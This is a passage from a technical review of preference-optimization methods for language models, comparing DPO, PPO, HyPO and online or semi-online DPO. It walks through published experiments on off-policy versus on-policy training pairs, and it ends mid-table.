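With scores between −2 and 2 and beta at 0.1, the divergence is at most 40. If the learned rewards have a mean squared error of δ on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the ideal policy is then at most proportional to

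$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: } C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\delta},\quad \varepsilon=2R/\beta$$

These bounds explain the direction of the difference better than its size. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are more than 10^51 possible ten-token replies. The reference model must give at least one of them a probability below 10^−51. If the policy can be any distribution, *C*_glo is therefore above 10^51, and the numerical value of the bound for DPO is useless. The local constant, *C*_ε, can also be enormous. A policy with a divergence of 40 could write one reply half the time even though the reference model gives it a probability of around e^−80. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that *C*_ε is reasonably small.

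The theorems also assume that the reference model generated the responses in the pairs. If other models generated them, a reward model could be accurate on the pairs but inaccurate on responses close to the reference model's own. PPO's guarantee would then require the pairs to cover those responses.

Shifting probability to an unseen response can also be the right outcome. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose three responses lie along a line, so that a change in one affects the others. For example, the replies could be curt, brief and polite, in that order, each with a probability of one third. The model is trained only on a pair that prefers brief to curt. Once the odds of brief over curt have grown by a factor of e, the probabilities are 9% curt, 24% brief and 67% polite. The chosen reply has become less probable, but the model has correctly generalized to favour the polite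 one. The same update would be a mistake if the reply at the far end were grovelling instead of polite.

### Adding PPO's penalty to DPO

The theory suggests that DPO lacks a penalty computed on the policy's own text. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds one. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new responses from the policy and uses them to penalize the policy's divergence from the reference model. It needs no labels for the new responses, and no reward model or critic.

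On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 44.4% with DPO and 50.5% with HyPO, and the divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rate was 42.2% with DPO and 46.4% with HyPO. These are averages over three runs. When Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with follow-up questions, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

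Since the labelled pairs were the same, the improvement must have come from the penalty. HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than published PPO results from a similar setup, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of PPO's advantage. A builder who can't replace an old dataset can still add the penalty, which requires only prompts and extra sampling.

### The same pairs under both optimizers

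PPO's average lead of 0.7 points in the equal-data comparison by Ivison and colleagues combines leads of 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning with a deficit of 2.5 in truthfulness. The differences for individual datasets show how little some of these averages mean:

| Pairs | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
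| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

*PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.*

Coding is the only area where PPO beats DPO on every dataset. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, and without that dataset PPO trails by 0.2 points. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's deficit in truthfulness, although PPO also trails on three other datasets.

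Training on Chatbot Arena pairs made the model less safe under both optimizers, but the drop under PPO was about half as large as under DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's voters prefer more toxic answers. A reward model would learn that preference too, but PPO can reinforce an unsafe answer only after the policy writes one, and the SFT model rarely did. The same mechanism might explain the results with Nectar. If a dataset's truthful answers are unlike anything the policy writes, DPO can raise their probability directly, while PPO can do so only after the policy produces something similar. Ivison and colleagues did not test either explanation.

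"Equal data" here means equal labels, since PPO also trains on text it samples. Those samples can change behaviour that the pairs barely cover. The PPO models were much more likely than the DPO models to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even without examples of it in the prompt.

PPO also depends on a reward model and its own set of prompts, neither of which DPO needs. With Llama 3 8B, the average score was 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 64.1 after DPO and 65.8 after PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When Ivison and colleagues added more mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's score. The same change had lowered the older 13B model's average by only 0.4 points.

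Xu and colleagues also had trouble with PPO. With a small batch size, it lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the success rate to 44.4%. When they compared PPO tuned this way with DPO on HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 42% of prompts and DPO's on 30%, with 28% tied.

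On competitive programming, the hardest task, DPO training on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset reduced the share of problems solved from 15.2% to zero. The model produced many meaningless snippets of code. PPO reached 22.4%, but its reward came from running tests on the policy's own programs, so it had more information than the pairs contained. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can fail badly on pairs unlike the SFT model's own output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

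### When only one side is unfamiliar

A pair can also be half familiar, for example when a builder pairs a textbook solution as the chosen answer with the model's own wrong attempt as the rejected one. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the two sides separately. For the familiar answers, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight attempts at each mathematics problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The unfamiliar chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and the unfamiliar rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table gives the percentage of answers after DPO that were fully correct on MATH, the source of the training problems, and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test set from elsewhere. Yan and colleagues' combined averages appear to weight the two test sets differently for the two models, so the separate scores are more reliable.

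| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Pairs in which Baichuan wrote both responses did best or tied for best in every column. Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data weakens DPO, but the 33B results are less clear. Every kind of pair improved that model on MATH. On SuperCLUE, pairs with one Baichuan response lowered its score by 5 to 7 points, while pairs with none did as well as pairs with two.

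A possible reason is that the two sources of answers are easy to tell apart in half-familiar pairs. Before training, the 33B model's average log-probability per token was −1.43 for the dataset's solutions and −0.35 for the Baichuan answers paired with them. Over 200 tokens, the gap in log-probability exceeds 200, so DPO can lower its loss by learning to distinguish the sources. In the wholly unfamiliar pairs, the averages were closer, at −1.28 and −1.15. However, the 13B model did worst on these unfamiliar pairs, so this cannot be the full explanation.

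Yan and colleagues instead blame how quickly rejected answers lose probability. In a toy model with ten possible responses, the probability of a rejected response collapsed sooner if it started out low, and training then spread probability to responses outside the data. The 33B model's rejected answers did lose the least probability when Baichuan had written both answers. But they lost nearly the same amount per token with dataset-Baichuan pairs (0.07) as with dataset-Qwen pairs (0.08), even though the SuperCLUE scores for those two kinds of pair differ by 8 points.

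The sources of the answers differed in quality as well as familiarity, and the 13B model was never trained on its own text. Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's answers because the 13B model wrote too few good ones. The 13B model's best result therefore came from answers written by a stronger model in the same family. A builder can compute the SFT model's log-probability per token for both sides of each pair. A dataset is suspect if one side is consistently much less probable.

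### Supervised training on the chosen responses first

The usual remedy for unfamiliar pairs, which DPO's inventors recommend for borrowed datasets, is to fine-tune on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model. Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, whose pairs have labels for both safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained their first SFT model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and trained a second further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. The table shows helpfulness relative to a model released with SafeRLHF.

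| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning helped DPO considerably but left it far behind PPO. It also made PPO's answers more helpful, so some of the benefit probably came from the good examples themselves.

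Filtering the pairs made a bigger difference to safety. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness to +2.46. Also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86, because the model learned helpfulness from those pairs. Removing pairs whose two responses make the same decision, as suggested earlier for refusals, can therefore remove the only pairs that train the model on a second goal.

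A more recent comparison comes from Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They took 4,000 training examples based on HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-5.1 writing the chosen answers for either adults or children. The rejected answers were saved outputs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. DPO started either from an Instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, or from that model after fine-tuning on the GPT-5.1 answers. The table shows win rates against the original Instruct model, leaving out ties:

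| Method | Qwen, from Instruct | Qwen, from SFT | Gemma, from Instruct | Gemma, from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 79.0% | | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, DPO's win rate is 35 points higher when it starts from the SFT model than when it starts from the Instruct model, but fine-tuning alone accounts for most of that gap. DPO added only 3 points to the SFT model's 79.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. DPO may have changed the Instruct model too little. It ran for 250 steps at a learning rate 625 times lower than the one for fine-tuning, and 344 of its 800 comparisons were ties. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have given a different result.

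The "direct reward" baseline uses GRPO, and its reward is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that Gemma 3 27B gives each new answer. Unlike the reward-model route, it doesn't fit the reward to the pairs, and it doesn't use the GPT-5.1 answers. Its 72.4% shows that reinforcement learning with a good outside judge can improve an Instruct model, but not that PPO makes better use of unfamiliar pairs than DPO.

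Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, is a closer comparison because it learns its reward by distinguishing the GPT-5.1 answers from the policy's answers. But its inputs include the same two Gemma scores, and it keeps sampling new answers from the policy. Starting from the Instruct model, PARED did no better than the direct reward on Qwen and much worse on Gemma. Most of its lead over DPO in those runs could therefore come from the outside judge and the fresh samples.

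Fine-tuning first also has drawbacks. The model learns to imitate the chosen responses whether or not they are better than its own. On Gemma, imitating GPT-5.1 produced no measurable gain over the Instruct model. When Wiliński and colleagues ran PARED on Qwen with UltraFeedback prompts and answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, the win rate was 71.7% starting from the Instruct model and 66.6% starting from the SFT model, though the intervals overlap. Fine-tuning also makes only the chosen responses more typical of the model, and if the rejected responses were the model's own, they become less typical.

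A compromise is to add a supervised loss on the chosen responses during DPO. Yan and colleagues point out that this keeps raising the chosen response's probability even after the rejected one's is close to zero. The imitation problem remains, because the added loss favours the chosen response regardless of its quality. Both the added loss and the separate fine-tuning stage make most sense when the chosen responses are clearly better than what the model writes.

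### Why a separate scorer can help at all

PPO's advantage over DPO on identical pairs is puzzling because a reward model can lose information about the annotators' preferences but cannot add any to what the pairs contain, and text sampled from the policy carries no new judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward and that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the ideal policies. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage.

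The apparent contradiction with Song and colleagues arises because their separation depends on the reward model having bounded scores, while DPO's implicit reward can be arbitrarily high for a response that the reference model almost never generates. The two routes therefore have different sets of possible rewards, whereas the equivalence theorem assumes the sets are the same. Song and colleagues also say that a reward model with unbounded scores could fail in the same way as DPO.

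Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because, for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. Annotators might prefer replies to the professor that apologize and propose a new date. A scorer only has to detect those two features, while a policy has to learn to write such a reply for any course, excuse and deadline, one token at a time. A limited set of pairs may be enough to learn the scorer but still fit many different policies, including some that write good replies only to the prompts in the data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, which is a much smaller set.

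To test this, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used DPO's loss on both routes, so that differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the comparison. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same pairs. They report evidence against three rival explanations: that online training merely stays closer to the reference model, that sampling from the policy makes the optimization easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They say only that none of these is a complete explanation, which is compatible with HyPO's gains from a better penalty. They found the least evidence against their own explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

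One objection is that reward models are usually not simple, since they tend to be as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that the function to be learned has to be simple, not the network, and that a large network can learn a simple function from few examples. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of how simple a learned reward is.

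The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will shrink when judging an answer is as hard as writing it. Ivison and colleagues' results loosely fit this prediction. PPO's most consistent lead was in coding, where errors are often visible in the answer, and it trailed in truthfulness, where a scorer also has to know the facts. But Ivison and colleagues did not design their experiment to test this, and PPO led in truthfulness on UltraFeedback.

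A more practical objection is that the simplest scorer that fits the pairs may be the wrong one. PARED uses a very simple scorer, a logistic regression on eight features of an answer, including its length. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted it once and then left it fixed, it rewarded length. During training from the SFT model, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while GPT-5.1's answers averaged 532. The win rate fell from the SFT model's 79.0% to 58.1%. Refitting the scorer on the policy's current answers gave a win rate of 85.8%, and keeping it fixed but removing length from its features gave 83.7%.

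Unfamiliar pairs make such shortcuts more likely because two different writers nearly always differ in some easily detected way. Checking for surface features that predict the label, as advised earlier, therefore matters most for these pairs.

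## When pairs sampled from the model itself beat pairs from other models

A developer who wants pairs that resemble the SFT model's output can sample both responses from that model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual procedure. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the cycle repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

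A program can score answers to mathematics problems. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had a model attempt each problem several times and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skipped roughly half of their problems because the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves in 95% of attempts yields a pair only about a third of the time, so easy prompts become less useful as the model improves.

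### How often the model writes new responses

Sampling pairs from the model itself takes the least compute when it is done only once, in a single batch. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a system for training research agents, the SFT model attempts each task several times and a scorer ranks the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task. After dropping ties, the developers had about 21,000 pairs, which they used to train the model with ordinary DPO.

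In iterated DPO, the policy trains on one batch, generates responses for the next, and repeats, usually for a few rounds. In fully online DPO, it generates new responses before every update.

These versions differ in how quickly they need labels. People can label a single batch over several weeks, because the responses don't change while they work. Iterated rounds each need new labels, and training pauses until they arrive. Online DPO needs labels within seconds. A run of 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each uses 128,000 labels, which can't be collected in advance because the model writes the responses during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls the cost of human feedback for this purpose prohibitive. In practice, the labels come from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks answers.

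Online DPO therefore brings back much of the work that DPO was supposed to avoid. It still needs no critic, but its reward model must be trained on comparisons that cover the text the policy will write. The policy can also over-optimize the reward model, as it can under PPO. Using a public reward model avoids collecting new comparisons, but the policy then learns that model's preferences, including any bias toward long answers.

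### What a pair does when the policy wrote both sides

Sampling from the policy changes what a DPO update means. Suppose that the policy still equals the reference model, that it writes two independent responses to a prompt, and that a judge picks the better one. Averaged over many such pairs, a DPO step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(2P(y\succ\pi)-1\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

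where *P*(*y* ≻ π) is the chance that the response beats another response from the same policy. To see this, note that every pair has a weight of one half at this point. A response gets a push up when it wins and an equal push down when it loses, so the net push is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

This is also the direction that most quickly raises the policy's win rate against its current self. Reinforcement learning with this win rate as the reward would start in the same direction, and so would IPO.

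Suppose a policy writes a polite reply 50% of the time, a brief one 30% and a curt one 20%, and a judge always ranks them in that order, splitting ties evenly. In comparisons between the policy's own samples, the polite reply wins 75% of the time, the brief one 35% and the curt one 10%. Their net pushes, or win rates minus loss rates, are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.8. The brief reply has a negative push even though it beats the curt one, because the policy writes the polite reply more often than the curt one. If the policy wrote the curt reply 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the brief reply would win 85% of its comparisons and have a push of +0.7.

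On-policy pairs compare each response with others the model can already produce. A stored pair that prefers a brief reply to a curt one still favours the brief reply after the model has learned to write better ones. The model's own pairs also become stale if it keeps training on the same batch.

### The case made in 2024

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples help if the reward model that scores them was trained on the same pairs the offline methods use. They built tasks in which length alone determined quality, so they could measure the true reward exactly. In one task, shorter responses were better, and the SFT model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best responses were of average length for the data, and the SFT model wrote such responses very often.

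The experiment varied freshness by having PPO sample between 64 and 256 responses at a time while using 64 for each update. In larger batches, the later updates used responses from an earlier version of the policy. Fresh responses led to faster learning and a higher true reward when the best responses were rare, but made little difference when they were common.

A model whose answers average 200 words may write a few of 120 words but almost none of 20. Pairs from one batch can train it to prefer 120-word answers to 200-word ones. Its samples will not include 60-word answers for the scorer to reward until this training has shortened its answers.

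Tajwar and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward model's comparisons consisted mostly of shortened responses. These comparisons covered the best responses, although the SFT model still rarely produced them. Online DPO, which uses fresh samples from the policy, again did better than both offline DPO and PPO in the two tasks where the best responses were rare. All the methods did about equally well in the task where they were common. The reward model can therefore be trained on pairs from other sources even when the policy learns best from its own samples.

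In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with another language model, an annotator that picks the better of the policy's two responses. The loss can be DPO or IPO, and developers can change what the annotator rewards by rewriting its instructions. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method beat both offline direct training and reinforcement learning with a reward model. However, a capable annotator may bring in judgments that a fixed dataset lacks, so the comparison with offline training doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

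In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of sampling from the model itself. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people to label the pairs in four public datasets, then trained the offline policy on those pairs with IPO. For the online policy, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which labelled the policy's own samples for training with IPO. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. They searched over learning rates and other settings only for the offline runs.

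Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the online policy did better because it saw a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Except on Chatbot Arena, this worked little better than training on the original dataset. Thorough shuffling hurt performance, though a small amount did not. This is probably because, when the pairs are thoroughly shuffled, the SFT model starts training on responses that only a much later policy would write.

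Better responses did not close the gap either. Offline training on pairs written entirely by the finished online policy raised the win rate only slightly above the SFT model's. Pairing an SFT response with one from an online policy after 800 updates worked better than pairing responses from policies after 800 and 4,000 updates. Both kinds of pair have a clear contrast, but only the first includes a response that the SFT model would have written.

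The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though their implicit rewards ranked slightly fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. Accuracy on the training pairs is therefore a poor way to choose between checkpoints.

Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their SFT model on all the responses in the datasets, chosen and rejected, so even the offline pairs resembled its output at the start. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much performance is lost as the policy changes and the pairs stop resembling its output, rather than how much is lost by using another model's responses. The main policies had only 770 million parameters. With larger ones, the shuffled collection came closer to online training on two of three tasks, while the gap for the original pairs narrowed more slowly.

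### How fresh the pairs have to be

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) tests the effect of stale pairs when all pairs come from the model itself. Two policies trained on summaries. One generated new pairs before each of five rounds, and the other made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The policy with new pairs made large gains, while the one that reused pairs stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. Part of the difference may come from variety, because the policy with new pairs saw five times as many distinct pairs.

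Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that generates the pairs is refreshed. "Semi-online" DPO refreshes this model only after a set number of training updates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on math problems and on requests from real chatbot users, using a public reward model to score responses to the user requests. Math500 is a set of competition problems, Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

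| Training | Sampling model renewed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

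Even the offline run used the model's own responses, so it did worse because those responses became outdated as the model trained, rather than because another model wrote them. On mathematics, refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates closed the gap. The same interval made training too unstable on the chat task, where 32 updates already covered all 1,000 training prompts. Online DPO did better on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other, so neither was clearly better overall. This fits the derivation above, in which an on-policy DPO update behaves much like reinforcement learning.

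Longer intervals save time because the sampling model can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel. DPO also uses less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one to waste fewer samples, but the results hardly changed.

They also tried adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement, but it did not help because the chosen responses were not losing much probability. Fresh pairs don't guarantee that chosen responses will keep their probability, as Razin and colleagues' experiment with refusals showed, but pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones may avoid the worst displacement.

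The scorer's weaknesses matter more in online training. In the chat experiments, the reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the policy's answers grew longer. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score to compensate. Training on chat alone also cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained on both chat and math, the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, and its Arena-Hard score was higher than that of the model trained only on chat.

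Repeated sampling can also make a model's responses less varied. In the mathematics runs, the policy's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer options under every method except offline DPO, where the measurement could have missed the change. A policy that always solves a problem the same way leaves the scorer with no differences to compare. Rewarding variety to counteract this had mixed results.

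### When another model's pairs do more good

The experiments so far mostly start from models whose own responses are worth comparing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, show what happens when they aren't. They trained several models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

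| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

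In the first round, Llama 3's win rate rose 3.1 points with off-policy pairs and 9.5 points with on-policy pairs. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs (12.7 points) than from on-policy pairs (5.6 points). Phi-2 gained 0.2 points with off-policy pairs and lost 1.6 with on-policy pairs, but differences this small between such low win rates mean little.

The most useful result comes from Zephyr's second round of training. After a first round on UltraFeedback's pairs, the model gained 12.5 points from pairs of its own responses but only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs. Training on off-policy pairs and then on-policy pairs brought it to 33.3%, almost 10 points above the next best sequence.

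Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model seldom writes responses the scorer would rate highly, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes some good responses and benefits more from high-quality comparisons, which its own samples can supply.

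A third set of pairs for Zephyr used responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct to separate the effects of diversity and quality from that of authorship. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. Llama's pairs raised the untrained Zephyr by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After Zephyr had trained for a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's. The value of the pairs evidently depends on the state of the model. Zephyr's own responses still gave the largest second-round gain when win rates were corrected for length. Without the correction, the win rates were almost identical, at 37.0% for Llama's pairs and 36.9% for Zephyr's own.

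### Testing a model before choosing its data

Sun and colleagues also propose a test of which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model with each of two from the off-policy dataset. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the test recommends training on them. Otherwise, it recommends the dataset. Before training, the model's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test picked the better source each time. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and the test correctly switched to its own responses.

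The theory behind the test imagines an ideal writer, π_G, for which the log-probabilities of any two responses differ by exactly their difference in reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The better source is the one whose probabilities more often rank two responses in the same order as this ideal writer's. Nobody can compute the probabilities for a dataset with many authors, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's. Under that assumption, the better source is the one whose responses are preferred more often when the two are compared.

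This simplification leaves out diversity, which is supposed to matter most in the early stage. A model that repeated one excellent reply could win every comparison and still be a poor source of pairs. Llama 3's responses would probably have beaten the untrained Zephyr's at least as often as UltraFeedback's did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much.

The test also gave the wrong answer once. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr had a share of 0.58, but UltraFeedback's pairs then raised its win rate by 8.5 points, while its own pairs raised it by only 5.5. When Sun and colleagues corrected for length, Zephyr's responses won just 46% of the comparisons. Anyone using the test should therefore correct for length and treat shares near one half as inconclusive.

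The pattern held for two more models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, which both did better with off-policy pairs in every setting. It mostly held for SLiC-HF, another loss that trains directly on pairs. But with that loss, Llama 3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when on-policy pairs followed off-policy ones, the order that had worked well for Zephyr under DPO. Builders may need to retest a schedule that works for one loss before using it with another.

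### Pairs from a much stronger model

A weak model might benefit from pairs generated by a much stronger one. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt from a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B and five from Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. A reward model picked the best and worst response from each set to form a pair. DPO on Qwen's pairs produced a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on Mistral's own. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already had extensive post-training, the models' own pairs did better.

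This partly conflicts with Sun and colleagues' third dataset, since pairs from one stronger model gave the untrained Zephyr no advantage over its own pairs. But the models that generated the pairs differ greatly in strength. Llama 3 8B is about the same size as Zephyr, while Qwen2.5 72B is about ten times larger. A large enough improvement in quality may outweigh the drawbacks of unfamiliar text and low diversity.

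To measure how unfamiliar a response is, Wang and colleagues use a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum over *v* is the average probability of a token that the model samples for itself. Dividing each token's probability by this average gives a fairer measure than the raw probability when many continuations are reasonable. If the options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.46, so the most likely token has a ratio of 1.3 and the least likely has a ratio of 0.22. The weight is usually above 0.9 for the model's own responses and below 0.6 for responses from other models.

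The InCo-DPO method has the strong model write only the first two, four or eight tokens, and the policy finishes the response. An opening can commit an answer to a good approach while keeping the response almost as familiar to the policy as its own text. In a separate check, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response, although this figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens. With this method, Gemma 2 9B reached a win rate of 60.8% on Arena-Hard, and the mixed responses beat responses from either model alone. The policy also sampled at a lower temperature, which makes its most likely tokens even more likely, so the borrowed opening may not explain all of the improvement.

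Pairs from another model can also help less than a model's own. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by aya-3B, and the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas EuroLLM's own pairs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper's conclusion that authorship matters and quality doesn't is too strong, because aya-3B has only a third as many parameters and the experiment doesn't show how well a stronger model's pairs would have worked. But the same kind of pairs improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, so they were not simply bad data.

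A builder who can't sample new pairs can fine-tune on the stored chosen responses before preference optimization. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that this made DPO's updates more stable for a model that handles images and text. However, fine-tuning doesn't update the pairs as the policy changes.

### Tasks with one answer and tasks with many

Pairs sampled from the model itself can work better on some tasks and worse on others, and an overall average can hide these large differences. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own. The same reward model labelled both sets. Compared with training on UltraFeedback's responses, training on the model's own raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and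 7.0 points on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations.

These differences nearly cancelled out, with an overall win rate of 27.9% for off-policy pairs and 27.3% for on-policy pairs. Each category contains only a fraction of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the category figures are uncertain, but the division is plausible. When a model attempts a calculation several times, its wrong answers contain the mistakes it tends to make, and the scorer can often identify them. When it writes several stories, they tend to begin alike and differ little. UltraFeedback's stories come from many models and include options that the model would seldom try.

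Mixing the two sources in equal parts worked better than either, with the total number of pairs held constant:

| Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
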